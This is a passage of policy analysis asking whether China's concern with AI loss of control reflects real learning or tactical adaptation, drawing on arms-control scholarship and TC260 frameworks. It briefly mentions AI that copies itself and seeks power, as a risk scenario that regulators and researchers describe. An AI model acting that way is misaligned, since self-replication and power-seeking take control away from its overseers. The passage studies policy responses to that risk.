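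### Changed beliefs or changed tactics?

Scholars had a similar argument about Chinese arms control in the 1990s. In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996), the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston asked why China had started to join arms-control talks and treaties it had once denounced. Chinese officials might have learned, coming to believe that arms control could make China safer. Or they might have adapted, keeping their old beliefs and aims but finding that joining served those aims better, for example by improving China's image without weakening its military much. Johnston thought adaptation explained most of the change, even though China by then had a growing community of arms-control experts with foreign contacts.

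In *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, Medeiros (2002) gave foreign influence a larger role in a related field, China's exports of nuclear and missile technology. He argued that American pressure and incentives helped bring China into international agreements and helped a community of Chinese specialists develop. These specialists then worked on China's commitments and how to carry them out. China issued binding export controls on nuclear and chemical goods in the late 1990s, more than a decade after it began to accept the principles behind them.

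This is a good precedent for a foreign idea becoming a Chinese rule, but American influence was much weaker on missiles than on nuclear exports. Chinese officials also treated some of their promises as bargaining tools that depended on relations with Washington, and American missile defence plans made them less willing to cooperate.

Johnston's distinction suggests some questions to ask about China's concern with loss of control:

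| Question | If beliefs changed | If only tactics changed | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the audience? | Officials and companies at home | Foreign governments and customers | Mainly domestic, including Politburo sessions and the agent guidelines |
| Does the concern survive a quarrel? | Yes | It fades when it brings no benefit | TC260 published its strongest warning in the same week as the "fear-mongering" remark |
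| What explains the timing? | New research or incidents | Summits, invitations and sales | Some of each |
| Does anyone accept a cost? | Required tests, delayed releases | Only words | Very little: no binding test, and Xi still promotes open-source AI |

The audience and the persistence of the concern suggest learning, at least among the people who write the frameworks, and they probably learned partly from foreign ideas. In 2024, when TC260 first described AI that copies itself and seeks power, foreign scientists had been writing about such scenarios for years, and the incidents of 2026 had not yet happened. Officials higher up may have learned more from the incidents.

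The leadership has made no sacrifices for these ideas, which suggests that it adapted them. Lu, of Eurasia Group, thinks that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have more reason to show that they share foreign audiences' concerns, especially in markets where Chinese and American companies compete. She leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati points to an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech, which seems to define human control broadly as preserving people's judgment and power in an age of AI. If Xi meant the same, he may have changed his mind about AI without adopting the fear of superintelligence that foreign researchers wanted to convey.

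The same policy can also reflect learning by advisers and adaptation by the government. Sheehan was told that in 2024 foreign contacts informed China it would need its own AI safety institute to be considered for the international network. Chinese experts who cared about safety used this to argue for an institute, and the government, which did not want to be left out, approved CnAISDA.

Schaefer of Trivium China expects Xi's speech to lead to more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish. If a compulsory test for loss of control made a Chinese company hold back a profitable model, that would be much harder to explain as adaptation.
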